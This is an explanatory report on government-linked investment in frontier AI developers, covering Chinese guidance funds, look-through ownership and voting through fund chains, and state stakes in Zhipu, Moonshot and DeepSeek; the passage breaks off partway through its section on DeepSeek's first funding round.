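# Government-Linked Investors in Frontier AI Companies

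## What counts as government-linked money in an AI company?

A government-linked investor is one that a national, provincial or city government owns, funds or directs. The term covers state-owned companies, the funds in which oil states keep their savings, and the venture funds that city governments set up to attract industry. Such investors now hold shares in many of the companies that build advanced AI models, though their holdings are often hard to see. In August 2026 the Beijing company of Moonshot AI, a Chinese model developer, had thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. In *Built and Owned* (2026), WireScreen used Chinese company records to trace the investors behind those shareholders and found eighteen government bodies that together held 18.1 percent. The shareholder register is also correct, because it lists only direct shareholders and the government bodies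 held their stakes indirectly.

When the subject is ownership, it is more useful to define a frontier AI company narrowly, as one that trains its own general-purpose models at or close to the best that anyone has. News reports such as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) use "frontier AI" more loosely, for cutting-edge artificial intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China meet the narrower definition. Firms that build products on somebody else's model do not, and neither do chipmakers or the owners of data centres, though governments invest in those too.

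### Why these companies look for such large investors

Frontier developers pay for computing power long before customers pay for the result. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, and had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Its stock-market listing in November 2026 and an accompanying private share sale brought in another $107.3 billion. That was still far less than the roughly $900.9 billion it had committed to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. A venture fund that invested a billion dollars at the listing price would have owned less than a tenth of one percent of the company.

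Sovereign wealth funds, the state-owned funds that invest a country's savings, can make investments as large as AI companies need. Semana's *Fondos soberanos superan los US$15 billones en activos* reports that researchers at IE University in Madrid counted 391 direct deals by 109 such funds between July 2024 and December 2025, worth $404 billion in total, or an average of about $1 billion each. The funds took part in more than half of all deals above $1 billion, and one dollar in three went to AI-related investments. Gulf funds alone invested $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to data from the consultancy Global SWF reported in Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). Recipients included Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

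State money is still not indispensable. The buyers in Anthropic's private sale were chip and cloud companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, and public stock markets supplied most of the $107.3 billion. But a developer that wants several billion dollars before going public has few investors to approach, and many of them work for governments.

### How a startup sells shares, and who buys them

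A startup raises money in rounds, each time selling new shares at a price based on a valuation of the whole company that it agrees with investors. If they value the company at $900 million before the investment and investors put in $100 million, the company is then worth $1 billion and the new investors own 10 percent. Each earlier shareholder's percentage falls by a tenth. Percentages fall again in the next round, so an ownership percentage means little without a date.

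An investor who supplies a large part of a funding round often negotiates for a seat on the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves major decisions. Someone with an observer seat attends board meetings and reads the board's papers but has no vote.

The buyer is usually a fund. In The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*, Lan, a Chinese economist, describes a fund as some people giving money to others, who invest it, with both groups sharing the returns. The usual legal form is the limited partnership, in which limited partners supply the money and a general partner invests it. The general partner chooses the deals and casts the votes that come with the shares, while limited partners usually have no say in individual deals. A fund may also be a limited partner in another fund, which may itself be a limited partner in a third.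 The startup's shareholder register shows only the fund that holds its shares directly.

### The kinds of government-linked investor

What separates these investors is mainly the distance between an official and the decision to buy.

A Chinese guidance fund is a public-private fund that a government sets up and partly pays for to draw other money into industries it favours. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language documents for *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* and found that most such funds aim to raise 70 to 80 percent of their money from "social capital". Many of the contributors of this capital are state-owned enterprises and state banks, so a fund can meet its target for outside money without much private money. The government's influence is moderately direct, since officials choose the fund's purpose, and bureaucrats and expert committees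 influence individual deals to a degree that varies by fund.

State-owned enterprises also buy shares with their own money. A telecoms operator or a state bank may have ordinary commercial reasons for a purchase, but it may not be free to refuse. China's State Council, in its *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), forbade local governments to force state firms and financial institutions to contribute to government funds, which suggests that some had been doing so.

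Sovereign wealth funds have an official test, which they wrote themselves in 2008. *What is a Sovereign Wealth Fund?*, from the funds' international forum (IFSWF), summarises the test as government ownership, holding foreign assets, and investing for financial objectives. Usually the government sets the mandate and professional staff pick the deals. Outsiders can easily check the ownership and the foreign assets, but they mostly have to take the objective on trust. The funds have also become less hands-off. A study by the accounting firm PwC, described in VCCircle's *Public funds ploughing cash into AI will 'own' megatrends shaping economy*, found the largest sovereign and public pension funds originating deals themselves and taking controlling positions.

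Public pension funds fail the official test because the policyholders ultimately own the money. They still count as government-linked investors because a state writes their rules, though in most countries the government has little involvement in what they buy. China is a partial exception. The State Council's 2025 opinions call for the national social security fund to put long-term capital into government investment funds, which makes this pension reserve more like a tool of industrial policy.

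National strategic funds are the most openly political of these investors. IFSWF counts them as a type of sovereign wealth fund and dates their spread to the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when states began to create development funds as part of domestic economic policy. Abu Dhabi's MGX and Britain's National Wealth Fund are recent examples. A minister can tell such a fund which industries to back, and the more this happens, the less the fund fits a definition of sovereign wealth funds that requires financial objectives.

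Lastly, a government may hold no shares now but acquire them later. For example, a ministry might lend a startup $20 million on terms that convert the loan into shares at the next funding round, at 20% below the price other investors pay. If they pay $10 a share, the ministry converts at $8 and receives 2.5 million shares worth $25 million. Some grants carry similar terms. Until the loan converts, the ministry is a creditor with no votes, and the loan does not appear in the share register.

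### What a stake carries

A shareholding may bring four things, and investors bargain over them separately.

Economic interest is the right to a share of the company's value, through dividends or the proceeds of a sale. Voting rights give the holder a say in what the company does, especially in who sits on the board. Information rights give the holder access to information other shareholders do not see, such as budgets, internal accounts or technical plans. A contractual veto lets the holder block specified actions, such as a sale of the company, a new issue of shares or a change in its line of business, regardless of the size of its stake. A stake is passive if it carries economic interest and perhaps an ordinary vote, but no board seat, veto or special information rights.

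The clearest evidence that investors can hold some of these rights without others comes from corporate investors. Staff at the FTC, the American competition regulator, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the agreements included equity and revenue shares, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, and the sharing of key technical and business information. Two of Anthropic's share classes separate economic interest from votes almost completely. Its founders hold, through their own company, a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no economic rights. Amazon and Google together own 28.4 percent of the stock in Class N shares, which do not vote except where the law requires it. A trust elects most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable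 Catastrophic AI Incident*. A sovereign fund could own a tenth of the company in Class N shares and have less formal say than a member of the public with one ordinary share.

A Chinese national AI fund holds only 0.28 percent of DeepSeek's Chinese company, by WireScreen's count, but it is the only outside investor with a vote under the reported terms of the June 2026 round.

### Following a stake through a chain of funds

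Take an invented case. A city owns 60 percent of fund A. Fund A owns 60 percent of fund B, and fund B owns 10 percent of a startup. The city's look-through share, meaning its indirect percentage of the startup, is the product of the holdings along the chain:

0.60 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.036, or 3.6 percent

If the startup is worth $1 billion, the city's 3.6 percent share is worth $36 million. If the city owns parts of the startup through several chains of ownership, its total share is the sum of those parts. For example, a 20 percent stake in a fund C that owns 5 percent of the startup would add 1 percent, for a total of 4.6 percent.

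Voting power can pass down a chain of companies without shrinking as the economic share does. Suppose for now that A and B work like ordinary companies, in which a majority owner decides. The city then directs A, which directs B, so the city decides how B votes its 10 percent. With 3.6 percent of the value, the city has 10 percent of the votes. (Fund C adds no votes because owning a fifth of a fund does not let the city direct it.) Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) state the general rule in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*. The owner's economic share is the product of all the fractions, while formal control passes down intact as long as each fraction is at least one half. Three links of 50 percent therefore give complete control of a company for 12.5 percent of its cash flow. In the invented case, the last link is only 10 percent, so the city controls a block of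 votes in the startup but not the startup itself.

This is not unique to China. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-De-Silanes and Shleifer, 1999) found that families or the state typically controlled large companies in 27 wealthy economies, with power well in excess of their economic stake.

The gap matters because it changes the holder's incentives. Suppose moving the startup's offices to the city would be worth $1 million to the city in jobs and taxes. The city bears only 3.6 percent of any loss in the startup's value, so it would gain even if the move reduced that value by $27 million. Bebchuk and colleagues prove the same point for controlling families who extract private benefits, and show that the distortion grows at an increasing rate as the economic share falls. Local governments do count such benefits. One Chinese investment banker, in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*,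 said state-backed investments come with calculations of employment, taxes and contribution to GDP. A tenth of the votes will rarely be enough on its own to carry such a move.

The city loses control of the votes if fund B is instead a limited partnership, with fund A as a limited partner and a private firm that takes no instructions from the city as general partner. The city's look-through share is still 3.6 percent, but the private firm now casts the votes for the full 10 percent stake. The reverse can also happen. If a city agency is the general partner of fund B and has put in 1 percent of the fund's money, the city's look-through share through that link is 0.1 percent, but it directs the votes for the whole 10 percent.

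The answer therefore depends on who the general partner is and how independent it is. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) write in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that in Chinese government venture funds a government agency acts as general partner and keeps a veto. Luong and colleagues write that the general partner can be an institution set up by a government agency, a state-owned investment company, or an outside professional manager. These sources may differ partly because they describe different layers of funds. CBBC Focus, the magazine of the China-Britain Business Council, notes that a guidance fund often creates sub-funds in which it is only a limited partner, and Beraja and colleagues find that 82 percent of government fund transactions pass through intermediate funds. A fund with a government general partner can therefore invest through a sub-fund that has a private general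 partner and holds the shares.

A formally independent fund may still be subject to government influence. The State Council's 2025 opinions call for funds to pick managers by market methods and for government departments to limit themselves to monitoring and appointing observers. Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China's $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020) reported that governments still commonly sent representatives to the firms and formed councils with power over investment decisions. Which arrangement a given fund uses depends on its partnership agreement, which outsiders seldom get to read.

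The look-through number has limits even as a measure of money. Luong and colleagues found that a government sponsoring a fund may promise to absorb other investors' losses, in which case a 60 percent stake in the fund carries much more than 60 percent of the risk. The number also depends on which investors count as the government. In its Moonshot figures, WireScreen separates state enterprises and guidance funds from government bodies and leaves out state-linked insurers. An analyst who classified these investors differently would get a different percentage from the same filings. Chains of funds can also extend beyond the layers that researchers trace. Beraja and colleagues followed government money through four layers, which was enough to connect a little over 90 percent of it to actual businesses.

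Turning a look-through figure into a measure of power is harder still. One common shortcut, the weakest-link principle, credits the ultimate owner with the smallest holding in the chain. In the invented case this gives 10 percent, which is right if the city directs both funds. But the rule would also give 10 percent if fund A owned only 15 percent of fund B and somebody else owned the other 85. *How Weak Is the Weakest-Link Principle?*, a working paper on large listed German firms, proposes instead to measure how much a holder's votes can affect the outcome, and the two methods give very different results. By this measure, a 10 percent block has no power over ordinary ballots if the startup's founder has 51 percent of the votes, and the city would do better to bargain for a veto.

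## How does a Chinese guidance fund move public money into a startup?

A Chinese guidance fund lets a government invest a small sum alongside a much larger sum from others. The central government introduced the term in 2005 in a three-paragraph decree, according to Wei, Ang and Jia's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (2023). The funds boomed between 2015 and 2018, which KrASIA attributes partly to budget rules revised in 2014. The rules let higher authorities take back money that a local government had left idle for more than two years, and local governments could avoid this by putting the money into a fund.

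### From a city budget to a startup

Suppose a city's finance department puts 1 yuan from its budget into a new fund. The government usually provides 20 to 30 percent of such a fund. At 25 percent, the fund's target is 4 yuan, and the city has to find investors for the other 3.

The 4 yuan go into a parent fund, which invests in other funds rather than in companies. Its managers choose several venture capital firms, and each firm sets up a sub-fund and raises more money for it from other investors. If the parent fund supplies 40 percent of every sub-fund, its 4 yuan become part of a pool of 10. The venture capital firms use the pool to buy newly issued shares in startups.

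The sub-fund therefore holds nine yuan from other sources for every yuan from the city's budget. If it buys 10 percent of a startup, the city's indirect stake from its budget money is 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.10, or 1 percent. The venture firm, as general partner, votes the whole 10 percent.

Officials often still have a say in individual deals. Luong and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm, which found that government finance and state-asset departments observed investment decisions at 31 percent of guidance funds, had final approval at 29 percent and held seats on the investment committee at 25 percent. This can mean a long wait for a startup. One venture capitalist in KrASIA's survey complained of losing months just to find out which cities had money.

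### Who supplies the rest

Much of the "social capital" that makes up the other 70 to 80 percent comes from state companies and state banks. In the first phase of the national semiconductor fund, which dates from 2014, for example, the finance ministry held 26 percent, an arm of the China Development Bank 23 percent and the state tobacco company 14 percent. A Chinese press analysis from 2018, which Luong and colleagues translate, found no private investors in the fund. In four provincial funds in Shandong, auditors found that the government and provincial state companies had supplied 80.5 percent of the capital.

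If state companies and banks supplied 5 of the 9 extra yuan in the invented city, the state would have put up 6 of the 10 yuan, but the city's budget would show only 1.

State firms have a reason to join guidance funds besides obeying the government. A former senior official quoted by Luong and colleagues explained that a state firm bears little political responsibility for losing money in a guidance fund, because it was following government policy. If it loses the same money with an ordinary venture firm, its managers have to answer for the choice.

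Estimates of the state's share across the whole market differ widely. The investment bank Lighthouse Capital told KrASIA that state-backed limited partners supplied 20 percent of the money in yuan-denominated funds in 2014 and 41 percent in 2023. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* (杨, 2025), a report in a Chinese securities newspaper, cites a Zero2IPO figure of more than 80 percent of committed capital for the first half of 2024. Zero2IPO counts every institution that the state controls or partly owns, which probably explains much of the gap. *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits* (Yue, 2025) attributes more than 80 percent to government investment funds alone. That looks like the same figure, described less precisely, and it overstates what the funds themselves contribute.

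### Requirements to invest locally

A city that puts money into a sub-fund usually wants some of it invested locally. The contract may require the sub-fund to invest a fixed percentage of its capital, or a multiple of the city's contribution, in local companies. If the city's parent fund supplies 40 million yuan of a 100 million yuan sub-fund, a 50 percent rule requires 50 million yuan of local investment, and a multiple of 1.5 requires 60 million.

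A startup from elsewhere can qualify by opening a subsidiary in the city or moving its headquarters there. Registering a local office may not be enough, since some districts count only companies that do real business locally, for example by paying taxes or social insurance. The startup takes on offices and staff that its product may not need. Relocation is common even in Beijing, which already has plenty of startups. By late 2024, eight industry funds there had made 167 investments worth 17 billion yuan, and nearly a fifth of the deals brought in a company from outside.

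The requirement also affects who invests in the startup. A fund manager who must spend half the money in one city has fewer companies to choose from, and Luong and colleagues found that some managers got around the rules by making investments that barely qualified. Executives at Chinese investment firms told Wei and colleagues that the leading venture firms could raise money without such conditions and tended to stay away, while weaker firms accepted them. The evidence for this is a handful of interviews in Beijing, but a firm that can raise money without conditions has little reason to accept them.

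These quotas were falling before 2023. A consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017 found that many required 50 percent and some only 40, down from the 70 percent that had been normal a few years earlier. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) told local governments not to set up funds for the purpose of attracting companies. It also encouraged them to reduce or abolish local quotas, but did not ban the quotas. Even the fund of Shenzhen's Futian district, which KrASIA's 2025 survey praised as one of the most relaxed in the country, still required 50 percent.

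### Buyback clauses

A buyback clause obliges a company to repurchase the investor's shares if a specified event occurs. In 2008 the city of Hefei, whose annual fiscal revenue was 30 billion yuan, invested 17.5 billion in the display maker BOE. BOE agreed to buy back equity once strategic investors arrived, and to base its supply chain in Hefei. Such a clause lets a city recover its money and reinvest it.

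A startup's contract often lets the fund sell its shares back if the startup misses a target or a deadline for listing on a stock exchange. For example, a fund might pay 20 million yuan for shares, with the right to sell them back after five years at the purchase price plus 8 percent simple interest a year. The fund keeps the shares if the startup does well, but if the startup has not listed by then, it owes the fund 28 million yuan, probably when it has little cash. A founder with such a contract has good reason to list early and to prefer products that will sell soon over research that might take eight years.

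A local government may also guarantee the returns of the outside investors in its fund, so that money recorded as their investment is really a loan to the government. Luong and colleagues found that local governments had used some funds for unauthorised borrowing of this kind. In January 2026, China's economic planning agency, 国家发展改革委, issued *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), which forbids government funds from adding to hidden local debt through loans disguised as equity and from guaranteeing the debts of companies or projects.

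In June 2026, guidelines from the State Council's General Office extended the ban on disguised loans to cover private investment funds in general. The guidelines also promised rules on "performance-bet agreements", the Chinese term for contracts that make a company or its founders pay if it misses a target, according to *从扩规模到提质量* (王, 2026), a credit-rating agency's commentary. Neither the guidelines nor the earlier ban abolished ordinary buyback clauses, so a startup may still have to sign one.

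### Who bears the losses

Besides promising to absorb other investors' losses, a government sponsor can give up part of its own returns. The Shenzhen Angel Fund of Funds, a 10-billion-yuan parent fund, gives some of its gains to the investors who join it. Terms like these may draw private investors to a young startup they would otherwise find too risky.

The people who run the fund have personal reasons to avoid investing in young companies. The chairman of Govtor Capital, the investment company of Jiangsu province, once said that his staff earned 300,000 to 400,000 yuan a year for work that paid 5 million to 10 million in the private market. Officials gain little from backing a great success but may be accused of losing state assets if an investment fails. Wei and colleagues link the fear of such accusations to Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, and write that local governments announced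 large funds and then held back from investing.

This caution favours companies that have already proved themselves. In 2018, a state financial news outlet reported that only 6 percent of guidance fund investments were at the seed stage and 19 percent at the start-up stage, with 42 percent in expanding companies and 31 percent in mature ones. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that when local budgets tightened in the late 2010s, many governments switched from buying shares to making low-interest loans, which leave the risk with the company.

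Policy has since become more forgiving of losses. The State Council's 2025 guidance told evaluators not to judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year, and encouraged exemptions from liability for managers who had done their work properly. Suzhou New District already offers its state investors such an exemption. The new evaluation system of January 2026 has 13 indicators and gives 60 percent of the weight to compliance with policy, according to 环球网's *四部门重磅发文,政府投资基金力挺新质生产力* (2026), a Chinese news report. Zhu's *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (2026) reports that the results feed into budgets and managers' appraisals. Officials therefore have less to fear from one bad investment in a favoured industry. Generative AI is one of those industries, so the change gives every city a reason to buy into it.

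### The move towards direct investment

Some local governments now skip the sub-funds and buy shares in startups themselves. Liang Sumin, a partner at Inno Investment Bank, told KrASIA that 20 to 30 percent of state capital used to go straight to startups and that the share was rising. In Beijing's Haidian district, home to many AI companies, the district government has committed, through a state company, 9.9 billion of the 10 billion yuan in the third phase of a state growth fund. The government share of a fund is usually 20 to 30 percent. The fund family has made more than 50 direct investments, including in developers of large AI models.

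In May 2025, Xiamen required at least 30 percent of its 5 billion yuan science and technology venture fund to go directly into seed-stage and start-up companies, according to the city government's policy notice, *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (厦门市人民政府办公厅, 2025). The government can supply up to 70 percent of the money, and managers can quickly approve projects below 5 million yuan.

With direct investment, a startup goes through one set of negotiations instead of several and gains a shareholder that can offer land, permits and customers. The city also casts its own votes, because it doesn't invest through a private general partner. The central government is less enthusiastic about direct investment than Haidian or Xiamen. The State Council's 2025 guidance permits both methods but encourages venture funds to invest through sub-funds, where professionals choose the companies.

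### What the early studies found

The two main English-language studies describe the funds as they stood in 2020 and 2021, before most of these reforms.

Luong and colleagues counted 1,741 guidance funds in the first quarter of 2020, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of their combined target of 11 trillion. Wei and colleagues counted 1,849 funds at the end of 2021 and found that 480 of them, or 26 percent, had reached their target. Another 61 percent were still raising money, so 26 percent is not a final success rate. Funds on the coast did better than those in the north-east. One executive said that governments in rich coastal provinces could raise up to 70 percent of a fund's target themselves, while some northern governments raised 10 percent and left the rest to the venture firms.

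Much of the money then went uninvested. Only 633 funds, or 34 percent, had made an investment by 2021 in the database that Wei and colleagues used, though they concede that it may miss some investments. In 2018, state auditors reported that 6 of the 36 funds they checked in 11 provinces had invested nothing. The audit covered far fewer funds but did not depend on public records, so the true share of idle funds probably lay between a sixth and two-thirds. Shenzhen, one of China's richest cities, closed 19 inactive sub-funds in 2021 and took back 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them.

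The two studies disagree about an earlier audit, from 2016, of 235 funds in 16 provinces. Luong and colleagues translate the finding as "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital", which seems to mean that 15 percent of the funds raised private capital. Wei and colleagues take the auditors to mean that private capital made up 15 percent of the money raised. The second reading is more likely, because "funds in place" in Chinese official usage normally refers to money that investors have paid in.

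Duplication was the other common complaint. Cities and districts alone had nearly 1,300 guidance funds by the first half of 2019, and one city in central China had almost ten for strategic emerging industries. Many regions had opened AI funds despite having few AI companies. According to a government researcher quoted by Luong and colleagues, Beijing had named seven strategic industries without expecting every province to invest in all seven, but local governments believed that each new field would bring more central money.

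Guizhou, a poor inland province, shows what can happen when a fund depends on one politician. Its capital, Guiyang, launched a Big Data Industry Fund in 2016 that expected to attract 100 billion to 150 billion yuan. The fund was part of a provincial strategy under Chen Min'er, a rising figure in the Communist Party, who left for another post in July 2017. Wei and colleagues found no investment by the fund as of 2021. Their explanation is that officials would rather launch their own funds than answer for a predecessor's, and that few local businesses needed big-data services.

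Luong and colleagues still judged the model very likely better than handing cash to favoured companies, and found a minority of disciplined funds that raised money and invested it well. The fundraising shortfall has since narrowed but not closed. Targets had reached 12.19 trillion yuan by 2023. *新规破解科创投资痛点* (张, 2026), another credit-rating agency's analysis, reports that investors had committed 6.44 trillion yuan to 2,023 funds at the end of 2024. Some of that money may not have arrived. The analysis still lists copycat investment and low tolerance of risk among the funds' problems.

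### The national funds

The largest new fund is the national venture capital guidance fund, which began operating on December 26, 2025. The central government put in 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) and aims for a total of 1 trillion yuan (Zhu, 2025, *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*). Each yuan from the central government is supposed to bring in nine more, the same ratio as in the invented city.

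The money passes through three tiers. A national fund company invests in three regional funds, which in turn invest in sub-funds. The regional funds cover the Beijing area, the Shanghai area and the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao region. Officials expect there to be more than 600 sub-funds eventually, which would average under 1.7 billion yuan each if the national fund reaches full size. At the launch there were 49 sub-funds and 27 investment projects.

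The terms of the national venture capital guidance fund address many of the old complaints about guidance funds. The fund has a life of 20 years, ten to invest and ten to sell, and the finance ministry has promised not to judge it on the losses of a single year or project. Sub-funds do not have to invest in any particular place. At least 70 percent of the capital must go to seed-stage and early-stage companies, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). Established AI developers would therefore have to share the remaining 30 percent with mature companies in chips, quantum technology, biomedicine and other fields. The 1 trillion yuan is a target, and guidance funds as a group have a poor record of reaching their targets.

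The National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan. That is less than the central government's contribution to the venture fund, but the venture fund has to spread its money over many industries.

### Guangzhou's fund, and why cities compete for AI companies

In April 2026 the southern city of Guangzhou launched an AI fund of 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion). The city will supply at most 35 percent of the money, and the city and its districts together at most 40 percent (Song 2026, *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund to Help Chinese City Become Global Vertical*). Outside investors must therefore supply at least 12 billion yuan. The first three sub-funds will have between 500 million and 3 billion yuan each. The fund has a minimum annual return threshold of 4 percent, which is modest for venture capital but suggests that the city expects its money back.

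Guangzhou wants to become a global hub for "vertical" models, which serve a single industry, and plans to develop hundreds of them by 2030. City-owned companies already ran more than 500 funds, and nearly 200 of these, with over 160 billion yuan in total, listed AI as a main field. Under the State Council's 2025 guidance, a government should not, in principle, open a second fund for the same industry.

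Cities want shares in such companies partly because shares, unlike subsidies, can earn back the money spent on them. Hefei's investment in BOE earned the city about 20 billion yuan and drew in more than 300 suppliers. When Hefei rescued the electric-car maker Nio in 2020 with 7 billion yuan, Nio moved its China headquarters there and built a factory. Since August 2024, national law has also barred local governments from giving selected companies special tax breaks or subsidies without legal authority, which makes buying shares one of the main ways left to attract a company.

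Local leaders also have a career incentive to attract startups, because they usually move on after a few years and can claim a famous company that arrives during their term as an achievement. Every city uses the same national list of favoured industries, so many pursue the same few companies. Much of this effort is wasted for the country as a whole, because a startup that moves from one city to another takes its jobs and taxes with it.

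An AI developer probably benefits a local economy less than a display factory does. It employs mostly engineers and can rent its computing power from another province, so it may never attract 300 suppliers. Guizhou persuaded Apple, Huawei and Tencent to store data there, but Wei and colleagues found that this added little to the local economy because local businesses did not use the data. Guangzhou's plan for thousands of test zones where companies can try out AI looks like an attempt to avoid that result by giving local industries a use for the models the city pays for.

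## How much of China's leading model developers does the state own?

Of the five independent startups that lead China's model-building, Moonshot has the largest traceable share of state money and MiniMax has none on record. The other three are Zhipu, DeepSeek and StepFun. WireScreen's August 2026 study covers these five and excludes Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent, which are established companies that build models alongside other businesses. None of the five startups began as a state company. Governments invested later, usually through funds, on terms ranging from ordinary shares to a place in a partnership that the founder runs.

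Most of the percentages below are stakes in the company that runs the business in China, because Chinese registers cover only that company. Most of the five developers started out with a parent company abroad, in which venture investors hold their shares. A government that owns 18 percent of the Chinese company may therefore own a different share of the whole group.

### Zhipu

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University's computer science department in Beijing in 2019. By early 2025 it was the only one of the five on a US government restriction list, and it was taking money from more than one city.

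Zhipu raised 3 billion yuan in December 2024. Verdict's *Zhipu AI raises $137m to enhance AI models* attributes the whole sum to Zhongguancun Science City, a state-backed investor from Beijing's main technology district. HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, which also draws on Reuters, lists Zhongguancun Science City as only one of the investors. That is more plausible for a sum that size. In March 2025 Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from a group that included Shangcheng Capital and the industrial fund of Hangzhou City Investment Group, a state company. The fund was a year old, and this was one of its significant investments.

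Hangzhou wanted to become a national centre for AI. It was already home to DeepSeek and was using its state-owned companies to back other developers. Zhipu stayed in Beijing, but it announced that the money would go into its GLM language models and into serving businesses in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, and the wider Yangtze River Delta. Guidance funds often ask companies to relocate, but Hangzhou seems to have accepted Zhipu's attention to local customers instead. Beijing's aims are less well documented, but once other cities were offering Zhipu money, it had a reason to invest to keep the company.

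Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026. Its prospectus put the holdings of government bodies at 4.9 percent and Tsinghua University's at a further 3.5 percent. Tsinghua is a public university, so counting it as part of the state brings the total to 8.4 percent. Tsinghua's holding goes back to the laboratory that Zhipu grew out of, whereas the cities bought their shares to benefit their local economies.

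The 4.9 percent may look low for a company that had raised billions of yuan with the help of city investors. Dilution is part of the reason, since every funding round shrinks earlier holdings and Zhipu had completed 16 rounds by March 2025. Classification may also play a part. WireScreen does not split the 4.9 percent by city, and its Moonshot figures count state companies separately from government bodies. If the prospectus makes the same distinction, the 4.9 percent could exclude shares bought by a company such as Hangzhou City Investment Group.

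### Moonshot

The eighteen government bodies behind Moonshot's Beijing company hold stakes of very different sizes. The National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages the national pension reserve, has 7.4 percent of the company, and the Shenzhen finance bureau has 2.7 percent. SASAC, the central agency that owns China's largest state companies, has 1.3 percent. The city of Yangzhou has 1 percent, and Shanghai's own SASAC has 0.8 percent. The other thirteen are provincial, city and district offices that together hold 4.9 percent, with no more than 0.6 percent each.

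The founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8 percent of Moonshot, and government bodies own more than a third of the rest, or more than 16 percent of the company. Their money came in by several routes. The direct shareholders include two investment partnerships, a growth fund with 11.8 percent and a technology fund with 4.0 percent. Even if governments owned both outright, their share would be only 15.8 percent, so at least one other shareholder must also have state money behind it. The state's stake is spread across eighteen bodies, most with tiny holdings, which looks more like the by-product of many separate investments in venture funds than a plan to buy into Moonshot.

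The pension fund's 7.4 percent belongs in a total of government money in Moonshot, because the council is a government agency. It is weaker evidence of government influence. The reserve exists to pay future pensions, and the council holds its share of Moonshot through a fund or partnership. If it is an ordinary limited partner there, others chose Moonshot and cast the votes. The State Council has asked the pension reserve to put long-term capital into government funds, so its investments may serve purposes beyond saving. But that request concerns which funds the council joins, and it gives the council no say over the startups those funds invest in. For judging control, 10.7 percent is the more useful figure, though even that includes holders who probably have no vote.

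WireScreen also traced 4.5 percent of Moonshot to state enterprises and 3.6 percent to guidance funds. Adding these to the 18.1 percent could count some shares twice, because state enterprises and guidance funds are often links in ownership chains that end at a government body. For example, if Shenzhen's finance bureau wholly owned a guidance fund that held 2 percent of Moonshot, that 2 percent would be counted under both the bureau and the fund. The combined share of the three groups is therefore between 18.1 percent, if the chains overlap completely, and 26.2 percent, if they do not overlap at all. State-linked insurers hold another 1.8 percent.

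Yicai Global (2026) relayed a report on May 19 that two more state investors, the Beijing AI Industry Fund and the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile, had appeared on Moonshot's shareholder list as a $2 billion round neared completion. China Daily (2026) also named a fund of Shanghai Guosheng, a state investment company. The state investors were joining a round led by the venture arm of Meituan, a private food-delivery company.

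China Mobile has commercial reasons to invest in Moonshot. It runs a large cloud business and has hundreds of millions of customers. China Daily expected that it could build Moonshot's Kimi assistant into its telecoms services and give the startup a steadier supply of computing power, neither of which a venture fund could do.

It is unclear how much of this the 18.1 percent includes. SASAC's 1.3 percent might include China Mobile's stake, since SASAC owns China Mobile's parent company. The stake would then also be part of the 4.5 percent for state enterprises, and the two figures can't be added because of this kind of overlap. WireScreen describes the direct shareholders as Tencent, individuals and investment partnerships, so China Mobile must have invested through a partnership, bought shares in a company abroad, or invested too late to appear in the filing.

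The register may also be older than Moonshot's latest funding. By August 2026 the company had raised another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*. If Moonshot issued all of the new shares in its Beijing company after the filing that WireScreen used, and no government body bought any, the 18.1 percent would have fallen to about 16.3 percent.

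### DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek had no outside investors before 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded. In April 2026 he held 84.29 percent of the economic interest and all the votes, according to company records reported in 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), a newsletter analysis, argues that Liang finally raised money to keep his staff. Rivals had hired away several of DeepSeek's researchers, and a company without a market valuation cannot offer employees share options with a clear price. Because DeepSeek did not need the money to survive, Liang could dictate the terms.

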